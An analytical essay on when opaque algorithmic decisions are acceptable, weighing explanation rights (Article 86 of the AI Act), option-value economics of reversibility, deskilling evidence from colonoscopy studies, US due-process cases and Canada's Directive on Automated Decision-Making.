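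Vaassen (2022) makes the same point with a thought experiment in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*. Every application for a government job goes through a system called GOV-1, which picks better candidates than any person or other program could. Rejected applicants can have a different system reconsider their case, and the government answers for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to spend the next year on grades, an exchange programme or the student union. Vaassen concludes that GOV-1 undermines people's autonomy, meaning their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals, even though it is reliable, fair and open to challenge.

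An appeal would come too late for this student, who needs the information years before applying. The government could provide it without opening up the system. Testers could vary the answers on the questionnaire and report which changes reliably affect the result. Vaassen admits that publishing the results could do some harm. If students learn that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, many will join for that reason alone, and membership will be a weaker sign of their skills. The argument is also weaker where people cannot change what the institution is judging. An asylum seeker cannot change what happened in their home country, although knowing the rules would help them choose which evidence to bring.

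### Accuracy and legitimacy

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, is concerned with legitimacy in the sociological sense, a widespread belief among the people under an authority that it uses its power rightfully. Abiri argues that people who cannot tell why a system acted have no basis for this belief, so opacity is a defect "regardless of the system's measured accuracy". The argument rests partly on research which found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority gives reasons they can understand.

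Abiri's main example of a useful technology that lost public trust is social media. It let far more people publish and organise, yet many of them came to question why a few companies should set the rules for speech. The example shows that good performance does not guarantee legitimacy. It is weaker evidence about opacity, because much of the complaint was about who made the rules.

Another problem with defining legitimacy by what people believe is that an opaque system everyone accepted would have no defect, and a soothing but false explanation might fix a defective one. Abiri also cites the philosopher Seth Lazar, whose standard avoids this problem. Lazar holds that those who run such systems owe the public enough reasons for a reasonable person to work out whether the system governs them legitimately. A system could fail this test even if people were content with it.

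Abiri does not ask for an explanation of every output. An institution could publish stable principles about what its system is meant to do and will not do, and send a short letter in plain language when a decision has serious consequences. It should also let people contest a decision and give them reasons in reply. Reversing the decision on request would not be enough, because the person would still not know why the system made it.

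### Article 86 of the AI Act

When Vaassen wrote, the draft AI Act gave people affected by a decision no right to an explanation, but the final law gives them one. Under the current text, published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system. These must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

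The right in Article 86 applies to decisions based on the output of almost any high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as software for credit scoring or marking exams. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, as under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They do not have to show that the decision was wrong. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions in which an employee makes the final choice.

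The article leaves out systems that help run critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can make further exceptions. It also does not cover most diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device, not because Annex III lists it. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc expects the article to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right.

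Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The text on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the summer's amendment postponed only parts of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. But the postponed parts include the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until those rules apply in December 2027, the right to an explanation probably covers no systems. After that, the Act covers older systems only if their design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that kept an old credit-scoring program unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though its customers could still rely on the GDPR.

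Supporters of Article 86 mostly value explanations for what people can do with them. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants explanations good enough for consumers to challenge a decision effectively. Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), says in a manual that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The article does less for the student in Vaassen's example, because it gives people an explanation only after the decision.

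### Whether anyone can give the real reasons

Human decision-makers may be unable to give their real reasons either. In one experiment, researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts such findings but argues that they don't make people always as opaque as machines. People who give a reason often commit themselves to it and act on it. A manager who blames a rejection on lack of experience will feel some pressure to hold the next applicant to the same standard. The stated reason can then be a good guide to the manager's later decisions, even if it explained the earlier one poorly. A program that generates explanations for a black box does not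 change how the black box decides the next case.

This does not help the rejected applicant if the manager made up the reason. But the experiment does little to weaken Vredenburgh's argument that people are owed an institution's rules and the reasons for them. A welfare office can publish both even if none of its staff understand their own motives.

A harder problem is that explanations software generates after a decision may not describe how the decision was made. A widely used program called LIME makes small changes to the details of a case, records how the system's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. If a bank's system refuses Steve a loan, LIME might report that a higher income would have changed the outcome. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, call this a rationalisation. The formula only approximates how the bank's system treats cases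 close to Steve's. Another applicant would get a different formula, and the system used neither. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, also thinks the explanations people want are difficult and perhaps impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

Vaassen replies that every explanation leaves things out. A method needs to reliably find the factors that make a difference, and researchers have to test whether it does for each use. The advice to Steve is useful if people like him usually do get loans once their income rises, even though the formula is not how the bank's system works. Otherwise, he may spend a year trying to raise his salary and still not get a loan.

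### Explanation and justification

Babic and colleagues think people are owed a justification for a decision, not a causal explanation of what led to it. A justification shows that good reasons support the decision, whatever its cause. For example, an American appeal judge usually reviews the reasons a trial judge gave, not the trial judge's true motives.

Their main example is Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. Tom would learn little about whether this was fair from a list of the variables that most affected the output. A justification would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected survival with those of other patients, and would show that his race did not count against him. If the algorithm had put fifty older, sicker white patients ahead of fifty younger, healthier Black patients, that ranking would be very hard to justify,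 even if someone could explain the calculation clearly.

Babic and colleagues think people may have a right to a justification for decisions about scarce medical care. In less serious cases, they think an institution could provide one on request, and they would not require one for every trade an algorithm makes on a stock exchange. They conclude that people can trust a reliable system whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works.

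This is a good account of what Tom wants to know, but a justification often depends on causal facts. The hospital cannot honestly say that race played no part unless someone has tested whether changing a patient's race changes the result. Even if the policy for allocating kidneys is sound, a clerk may have entered Tom's age incorrectly. Babic and colleagues allow a similar exception in their legal example, where evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would matter however good the written reasons were.

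### Two uses of reasons

Reasons help people contest a decision, but an institution may also owe people reasons as a form of respect. Babic and colleagues suggest that a patient who is refused care should get an explanation they can understand, even if it does not improve the decision or help to overturn it. They also warn that institutions can use reasons merely to placate people.

Explanations have a substitute only in their use for contesting decisions. Suppose a second, independent system rechecks a welfare office's refusals every night, and the next morning staff pay anyone who was wrongly refused, with compensation for the delay. If the recheck finds mistakes at least as reliably as claimants with explanations would, claimants no longer need explanations to get mistakes corrected. That condition is demanding, because a second system can share the first one's fault. One that also spread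 yearly income evenly would have confirmed the mistaken Australian debts, and people spotted that fault because they had learned the rule.

Even a perfect recheck would not help someone the office had rightly refused, because there would be no mistake to reverse. That person may still want to know whether to apply again next year, or whether the rule is fair. The office could answer much of this by publishing its rules in advance. But the person's claim to respect is harder to satisfy without telling them why they were refused.

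It is less clear how much accuracy or money an institution should give up to provide reasons. Vredenburgh says the sacrifice must be tolerable, and Vaassen says transparency is not worth every sacrifice. Neither says how to weigh an explanation against, for example, a cancer that a less accurate system would miss. But if institutions owe reasons even to people they have treated correctly, being able to undo mistakes reliably is not enough to make opaque decisions acceptable.

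## The view that oversight should follow reversibility

Some people think how much oversight a system needs depends on whether anyone could find and undo its mistakes. If so, they would accept a more opaque system and let it act more freely, but otherwise they would want someone to check each decision before it takes effect. Canada's directive on automated decisions already includes reversibility among the criteria for grading a system's impact, and several frameworks for AI agents call for human approval before irreversible actions. The reasoning comes from economists in the 1970s who were trying to work out when to build on wilderness.

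### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased toward approving irreversible development. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that a planner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second, because it cannot become wild again. If the planner preserves it, they can choose again in the second period, when they will know which use is worth more.

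A planner who ignores the coming information would estimate the average future benefit of each use and choose the larger average. A planner who waits for the information can choose the larger actual benefit. Economists call the difference the quasi-option value:

quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D and P are the future benefits of development and preservation, and E means the average over all possible futures. The value can't be negative, because a planner who learns the truth can still make the choice they would have made without it. It is positive if learning the truth might change that choice. The value doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk, so even a planner who cares only about average results should count it.

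Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the geysers of Yellowstone National Park as an example. Protecting the park leaves open the option of developing it, because Congress can repeal the protection if the United States later needs the energy under it. But if power stations draw off the hot water, the pressure underground falls until the geysers stop, and no known technique would bring them back.

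Pindyck (1990) applied similar reasoning to companies in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, and later developed it with Avinash Dixit in a 1994 book. Pindyck imagines a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal chances, and stay there. With future income discounted at 10% a year, building now yields an average profit of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields an average of $386 in today's money. The flexibility to wait is therefore worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because it would lose more income by waiting than it would gain from knowing the price.

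### What an undo is worth

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent about to merge two customer databases. Suppose the records match with probability 0.6, in which case the merge gains the company 10. Otherwise, the merge scrambles the records and loses the company 12.

| | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Merge now, with no way to undo it | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 | 1.2 |
| Pay 1 to wait while an employee checks whether the records match | 0.6 × 10 − 1 | 5 |
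| Merge now, and pay 2 to undo a bad merge | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 | 5.2 |

An irreversible merge makes a small profit on average, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Checking first is much better because it avoids the loss. An undo is slightly better still, since the company pays for it only when a merge goes wrong but pays for a check every time. This is the economic case for letting a system act without asking when its actions are easy to undo. The backups that make an undo possible are worth 4 per merge if nobody is available to check the records, but only 0.2 if an employee can check them for 1.

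The quasi-option value is 4.8, the difference between the company's average result when it knows whether the records match (6) and when it doesn't (1.2). In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives a corresponding rule for investment, which is to commit only when delay costs more than the expected value of waiting for information. By that rule, an irreversible merge should go ahead without the employee's check only if the check would cost more than 4.8.

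Dixit and Pindyck instead measure the option's value by subtracting the value of the best choice when the company must act now or never (1.2) from the value of the best choice when it can wait (5), which gives 3.8. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that this measure differs from quasi-option value, although Fisher had argued that the two are equivalent. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who is going to wait anyway, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure also accounts for what they give up by waiting. An organisation deciding whether to add a check needs Dixit and Pindyck's measure, because a check can produce useful information and still not be worth adding.

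On either measure, waiting has no value unless someone learns something. If the agent waits but nobody looks at the records, the company loses 1 to the delay and then takes the same gamble, which leaves it with 0.2, less than if it had merged at once. An approval step has the same effect if the approver cannot tell a good merge from a bad one. So irreversibility is a reason to add a check only if the checker can learn something.

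The economic result is firm for a yes-or-no choice like this one, but it has exceptions when the choice is how much to do. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies these ideas to AI. Li argues that software designed to maximise expected value will tend to commit too early, because it treats an irreversible decision as a one-off calculation and ignores the value of staying flexible. Li gives the example of a $500 million trade that takes a single keystroke. For tasks with features like this, Li wants people to lead and AI to support them. But the mistake Li describes is leaving out the option to wait, and a program that compared all three rows of the table would not make that mistake.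 Irreversibility also does not settle who should decide, since a trade is just as final when a person makes it.

### A simple model of lasting harm

*The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes the converse point that if an investment is fully reversible, uncertainty about the future gives no reason to delay it. Few decisions are fully reversible, however. Fisher and Krutilla treat reversibility as a matter of degree, and they would give extra weight to preserving something even when people could restore it, if restoring it would take too much money or time.

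People also have to notice a mistake before they can undo it. The calculation for the merge with an undo assumes that someone spots every bad merge. If people spot only a share d of them, merging with an undo is worth 1.2 + 4d, which beats checking first only if d is above 0.95.

A simple model combines these points. It is an illustration with invented numbers:

expected lasting harm per decision = p × [H(1 − dr) + dc]

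Here p is the error rate, and H, the decision's stakes, is the harm an error does if nobody corrects it. The correction rate, d, is the share of wrong decisions that people find and overturn. The restored share, r, is the share of an error's harm that they remove by overturning the decision, and c is the cost of each correction. On average, corrections remove a fraction dr of the harm and add a cost of dc per error.

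Imagine two cities that use the same software to stop housing benefit for people it judges ineligible. The software is wrong 5% of the time, an uncorrected error does 100 units of harm, and a correction costs the equivalent of 2 units. The fast city corrects 90% of errors, and its prompt back payments remove 95% of the harm. The slow city corrects only 20%, and by the time it does, many of the claimants have lost their homes, so the back payments remove only 30% of the harm.

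Either city could also have an employee review every decision before the payments stop. The review would cost 1 per decision and catch half of the errors.

| | d | r | Lasting harm per decision | Harm the review would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast city | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.815 | 0.41 |
| Slow city | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.72 | 2.36 |
| Slow city, if it found most errors | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.74 | 1.87 |
| Slow city, if it restored most of the harm | 0.2 | 0.95 | 4.07 | 2.04 |
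| Fast city, with opaque software that halves d | 0.45 | 0.95 | 2.91 | 1.45 |

The software is equally accurate in both cities and the stakes are the same, but the slow city has nearly six times as much lasting harm. The review is worth doing in the slow city but not in the fast one. A regulator who looked only at accuracy and stakes would require the same review in both.

The slow city gains fairly little from finding more errors if it still cannot repair the damage, or from better repairs if it still misses most of the errors. It has to improve both detection and repair to match the fast city.

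The model leaves out a lot, including correct decisions that someone overturns by mistake. It adds up harm to different people as if it were a single quantity, and it assumes that the errors the employee catches are typical. If the employee mostly caught obvious errors, which claimants would have got corrected anyway, the review would be worth less.

### How opacity affects the correction rate

Opaque software may be a problem even for the fast city. The city corrects most errors, but perhaps only because claimants get reasons they can dispute. For example, a claimant whose letter says that her income in March was over the limit can send in her payslip for that month.

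If the fast city switches to opaque software and the correction rate falls by half, to 0.45, lasting harm rises from 0.815 to about 2.9, and the employee's review becomes worthwhile. The opaque software would need an error rate of about 1.4% instead of 5% to make up for the lost corrections through accuracy alone.

The halving is an assumption. The real effect could be larger or close to zero, depending on how people find out about errors and how much they can repair afterwards. In the slow city, halving the correction rate to 0.1 raises lasting harm only from 4.72 to 4.86, because corrections there were achieving so little. Explaining decisions better would not help that city much unless it also acted on complaints before people lost their homes.

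People can notice some errors without knowing why the AI made them. A company will notice that its live database is gone even if it doesn't know why the agent deleted it, and a supplier will complain about an unpaid invoice even if nobody can work out why the software skipped it. In such cases, opacity has little effect on the correction rate, and a reliable undo is a good reason to accept the opacity.

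Other errors look just like correct decisions. A refused loan applicant doesn't know whether the bank made a mistake, and the bank never sees whether she would have repaid. The wrongful Australian welfare debts were also hard to spot. A clerk could have cancelled any of them in minutes, but that didn't help people who had no reason to think theirs was wrong.

Reversibility therefore justifies opacity only where people can discover errors without an explanation of the decision. An institution that relies on this argument should be able to say how it would find its mistakes. A bank, for example, could lend to a small random sample of the applicants its software rejects and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of the loans, but it would learn how often the software is wrong without needing to understand how it works.

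### Reversible decisions that do grave harm

One objection to the view is that a decision can be easy to reverse and still do serious harm. Police who arrest a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match can release him the next morning, but he may already have lost his job.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. He distinguishes two meanings that are more useful. Economists use the word for a loss of flexibility, which option value measures, while environmental ethicists use it for the loss of something distinctive that nothing else can replace. A wrongful arrest may leave the police with almost as much flexibility as before, even though the man they arrested cannot get back the night he spent in a cell.

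The model can partly account for this, because r measures how much of the harm people remove, not how quickly they cancel the order. If the man's release makes up for only a third of the harm of his arrest, r is about 0.33, even if the police apologise within the hour.

Estimating r also involves judging whose loss counts. Fisher and Krutilla point out that a replanted forest may satisfy most campers but not people who value untouched wilderness, much as a skilful copy of a painting satisfies most museum visitors but not a collector. An official who has never lived on benefits could overestimate how much a late payment puts right.

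Stakes still matter when the restored share is high. If an uncorrected error in the fast city did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the lasting harm would be about 7.3 units per decision, more than in the slow city. So reversibility cannot replace stakes as a criterion. It is most useful for comparing decisions with similar stakes, as with the same software in two cities.

### When waiting is irreversible too

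Refusing to act can also do permanent damage. Sunstein raised this problem for the precautionary principle, which tells regulators to guard against a possible danger before scientists have proved that it is real. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, a Cato Institute essay, he criticises a strong version of the principle that covers more than serious or irreversible damage and makes whoever proposes an activity prove that it is safe. He objects that this version forbids every option, since regulating and doing nothing both carry dangers.

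A rule that AI systems may never take an irreversible step without permission has a similar weakness, because waiting for permission can also do irreversible harm. Suppose an AI security agent notices an intruder copying a company's customer files. Shutting the server down would interrupt everyone's work for an hour, while waiting for a manager's answer would let the intruder copy more files, which the company could not undo.

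The economic argument allows for this, because it compares courses of action without a built-in preference for doing nothing. Preserving Yellowstone is the cautious choice only because Congress can change its mind later. The OECD notes that the cost of a policy can be as irreversible as the loss it is meant to prevent, since money spent on specialised equipment is hard to recover. In the database example, merging at once is better on average, even without an undo, if there is more than about a 63% chance that the opportunity to merge will disappear while the employee is checking.

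Overseers therefore need to ask which of the two possible mistakes would be easier to put right. This question helps in Durán and Jongsma's case of a premature baby whose doctors believed a prediction of infection but disagreed about whether to act on it. The doctors can stop the antibiotics if the baby turns out to be healthy, although the drugs may already have had side effects. An untreated infection could kill the baby. That is a reason to treat, but its strength depends on how likely the infection is.

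Organisations can often avoid choosing between acting and waiting by trying something on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can install an AI system in full, run a limited pilot, or wait for better technology. The pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari also finds that faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay a full installation, if a system installed today would be hard to upgrade. These results come from a mathematical model and still need testing on real companies.

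### When small decisions add up

One course of antibiotics barely affects how well the drug will work for other patients, but millions of courses breed resistant bacteria. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study risks of this kind, in which the damage depends on total exposure over time. Their examples include asbestos and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Someone who looked at each decision separately could correctly judge each one harmless and still miss the damage they did together.

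Repeated use of AI may gradually weaken people's skills. Using a program for a day is easy to reverse, since anyone can switch it off the next morning. But doctors who use it for years may become worse at working without it.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the large bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The software then switched on or off automatically by date, so doctors had it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software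 arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to prompts become less focused and less motivated when they work without them.

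The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods and other things changed between them. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme and the centres had more room for other patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. The results on days with AI give this idea some support. Doctors using the software found adenomas or cancers in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. A lower rate both with and without AI would fit a cause that affected all examinations, such as workload or a change in the patients.

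A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
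|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. This is less reassuring about the less experienced doctors. By the final phase they had on average 17 months more practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

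The two studies may both be right, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, the loss is reversible too, but a hospital would have to go without the software for some time to reverse it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

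Deskilling would be a particular problem for anyone who relies on reversibility, because people need skill to notice mistakes. Detection in the Polish study fell by about a fifth. If the fast city's correction rate fell in the same proportion, from 0.9 to 0.71, its lasting harm would roughly double, from 0.815 to 1.7. The software would be just as accurate and the city could still reverse any decision, but its staff would miss more errors.

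Fisher and Krutilla compare the extinction of a species to the death of a craft. The loss of one animal or one craftsman rarely matters to society, but the loss of the last people who know how to do something permanently removes an option. A hospital could check whether its doctors can still manage without the software by having them work without it at regular intervals and comparing their detection rates with earlier ones, though some patients would miss out on the software's help on those days.

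## Whether rules can treat reversibility separately from stakes

Someone who judges decisions by their stakes can accept the economists' argument and still see no need for a separate criterion for reversibility, since a sound measure of stakes already includes permanence. In practice, the result depends heavily on how a rule combines permanence with other factors, and existing rules do this very differently.

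### Stopping benefits before a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government to take people's property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court interprets property to include benefits that people are legally entitled to. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), welfare recipients in New York City challenged a procedure that let officials stop payments before holding a full hearing. Recipients who won the hearing received all the withheld payments.

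The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, and that recipients must be able to speak in person and question the witnesses against them. It reasoned that an eligible person without welfare might have nothing to live on while waiting. People who spend their days looking for food also find it harder to fight a decision. So the harm from a wrong decision could make the decision less likely to be corrected.

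In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Court let officials stop disability benefits before a hearing. George Eldridge could see the evidence and reply in writing beforehand, and he would have received full back payment if he had won a hearing afterwards. The Court weighed three factors, which American courts still use to decide how much procedure the government owes someone:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
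2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra safeguards

Reversibility isn't one of the listed factors. The Court considered it as part of the private interest, because the prospect of back payment meant that Eldridge's only interest was in receiving the money without interruption. The stakes view says permanence should be treated this way, and doing so helped to change the result.

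But back payment was available in both cases, so it can't explain why the Court decided them differently. The Court noted that welfare goes only to people in financial need, while a disabled worker may have savings or a spouse's income, or be able to claim welfare. Late payment would therefore usually repair more of the harm to a disabled worker. The Court also thought that officials could judge doctors' reports on paper more reliably than the disputes about honesty that often arise in welfare cases.

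Eldridge's own case shows the weakness of reasoning about the usual claimant. According to the dissent, the family lost their home to foreclosure and had their furniture repossessed after the benefits stopped. Back payment would have restored Eldridge's income but not necessarily his house. The majority acknowledged that claimants typically waited more than a year between losing benefits and getting a decision after a hearing.

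The majority also considered the opposite mistake of continuing to pay someone who is no longer eligible. The government had a legal right to recover such payments, but the Court expected it to get little of the money back. Both mistakes were therefore partly irreversible, and the Court had to decide who should bear the loss during the wait.

In the disability decisions the opinion discusses, claimants who appealed after losing an internal reconsideration won 58.6% of the time, but the overall reversal rate was 3.3%. Both figures can be right because the lower one also counts people who never appealed. The Court warned that such statistics rarely measure a procedure's fairness well, particularly because claimants could submit new medical evidence along the way.

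The correction rate is the share of wrong decisions that are later reversed, and neither figure measures it. Suppose officials stop benefits for 1,000 people and later restore them to 33, all of whom were wrongly cut off. If 66 of the original decisions were wrong, the correction rate is 50%, but if 330 were wrong, it is 10%. Finding the actual rate requires checking the cases that people did not contest.

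### Canada's four levels

Canada's government grades the software it uses for its own decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples of these decisions in the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) include who can enter Canada, who qualifies for a benefit and whom the civil service should hire.

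The 2023 version of the directive described four levels and attached stricter requirements to the higher ones.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely size of the impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Likely permanence | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
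| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A person | A person |
| Explanation | A general one, published | A personal one for anyone refused a benefit or service, or facing regulatory action | As at Level II | As at Level II |
| Outside experts who must review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Approval before use | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

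A department could also satisfy the review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The requirements for notices and staff training were also stricter at higher levels.

This seems at first to make oversight depend on reversibility, since software can act alone if its mistakes are likely to be reversible, and a person has to decide if they are not. The requirement for a personal explanation starts one level lower, at Level II, where software may still make the decision. That makes sense if explanations help people contest mistakes, because a human official may never look at a case unless someone contests the refusal.

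But the size and permanence of the impact rise together in the table. The directive had no level for a small but permanent harm, such as an embarrassing disclosure about one person, or for a grave but brief one, such as a night in a cell. Permanence was also not a condition for entering a level. The 2023 text described Level I decisions only as ones that "will often lead to" reversible and brief impacts, and it used the same phrase for the other levels.

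### How a questionnaire sets the level

A department finds its system's level by filling in a questionnaire. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, describes the current version, which has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of the maximum puts a system in Level I, and Levels II, III and IV start at 26%, 51% and 76%.

| Subject of the questions | Maximum points |
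|---|---|
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Type of decision | 8 |
| Impact | 52 |
| Data | 55 |
| Total | 169 |

The impact questions cover reversibility along with rights, health, economic interests, the environment and several other matters. The worst possible answers to all 20 would add up to only 31% of the maximum score, so a system would need about 35 more points from the other subjects to reach Level III. The data questions can contribute more points than the impact questions.

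The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains one question about reversibility, which is whether the decision's impacts are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. This is better than asking only whether an official can cancel the decision. A separate question covers how long the impacts could last.

"Reversible" scored 1 point in an assessment that Employment and Social Development Canada, the department that runs unemployment insurance, completed on an older version of the tool. If each worse answer adds a point, "irreversible" scores 4, so changing the answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" adds 3 points. That is 1.8% of the current maximum, while each level covers about 42 points. Changing the duration answer in the same way would add another 3 points, for a total of 6, or 3.6%. The exact values matter little,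 because even if "irreversible" were worth 10 points, the change would add only about 5% of the maximum.

So the reversibility question can change a system's level only if the system is already close to a boundary. A system with 84 points, for example, would be in Level II, and 3 more points would put it in Level III. For a system further from a boundary, a department could change its answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" and keep the same requirements.

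Employment and Social Development Canada's assessment, published as *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, was close to a boundary. It concerns a program that predicts whether recalculating someone's unemployment benefit would raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close old files in which the program predicted no change, so that officials could concentrate on the others. About 300,000 new recalculations come in each year, and the number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

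The program scored 30 points. An older edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives a maximum of 126 points, so the score was about 24%, in Level I. Answering "irreversible" would have raised it to about 26%, in Level II. The department would then have had to use an outside reviewer and give personal explanations for refusals, but the program could still have acted without an official's approval.

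Data questions supplied 18 of the program's 30 points. Using data from several sources added 4 points, and connecting to other computer systems added 4 more. Each of these two factors therefore counted for more than the likely difference between a reversible impact and an irreversible one.

The department also gave little support for its answer. The form asked why the impacts were reversible and brief, and the department pasted in a paragraph about reducing the backlog. Elsewhere, it acknowledged that the worst outcome would be to classify someone who was owed a higher benefit as needing no change. It promised random checks by staff and a recalculation for anyone who asked about their file. The answer "reversible" may have been correct, since an official could easily pay the missing money. But a claimant who didn't suspect an underpayment would have no reason to ask, so many of the mistakes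 may never have been found.

The scoring rules weaken the question further. A department that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, so one that does not know whether it could undo a decision's effects should tick "reversible". Cautious rules would treat an impact as permanent until the department had shown that it could repair it.

The tool also deducts 15% from the risk score of any system that earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards. A system with 95 risk points, in Level III, would fall to about 81 points, in Level II. That drop is nearly five times the likely effect of the reversibility question. Under the 2023 directive, the move to Level II would have removed the requirement for a person to make the final decision. Some safeguards, such as a process for challenging decisions, make mistakes easier to undo, but others, such as consulting people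 inside and outside the government, may improve a system without helping anyone it has already harmed.

### Changes to the Canadian rules

In November 2024, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed moving permanence into the main description of each level. A Level I decision would likely have little or no impact, and any impact would be "easily reversible, and brief". The proposal also added the context in which the system works and the risk from the data it uses as considerations.

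This made reversibility look more important but also placed it among more factors. The Secretariat's older guidance said that reversibility and duration were what distinguished the levels, although they were only two of 51 risk questions. The current guidance describes the scoring more accurately, saying that levels "also vary" with reversibility and duration, along with context and data. The share of points available for impact has changed little, from 33% (42 of 126) to 31% (52 of 169).

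The proposal's practical requirements would do more for reversibility. Software could still make decisions alone at Levels I and II, but staff would have to be able to override them. Departments would have to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use the records to fix problems. They would also have to give people a "timely, effective, and easy to access" process for challenging decisions. A senior official would have to approve even a Level I system.

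These requirements are meant to make decisions reversible, so they do not depend on anyone correctly guessing which decisions can be undone. They apply at the levels where software acts alone. They could raise the correction rate by showing staff where the software tends to go wrong, but overriding a decision does not by itself repair the harm already done.

The current directive keeps the four levels. According to the current guidance, higher levels bring more human involvement and a stricter type of peer review, and departments must offer ways to challenge a decision at every level. Departments must also approve their assessments when they update them, as the Secretariat proposed. The score still sets the level, so an answer about reversibility cannot by itself require a person to make the decision.

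### Severity in human rights assessments

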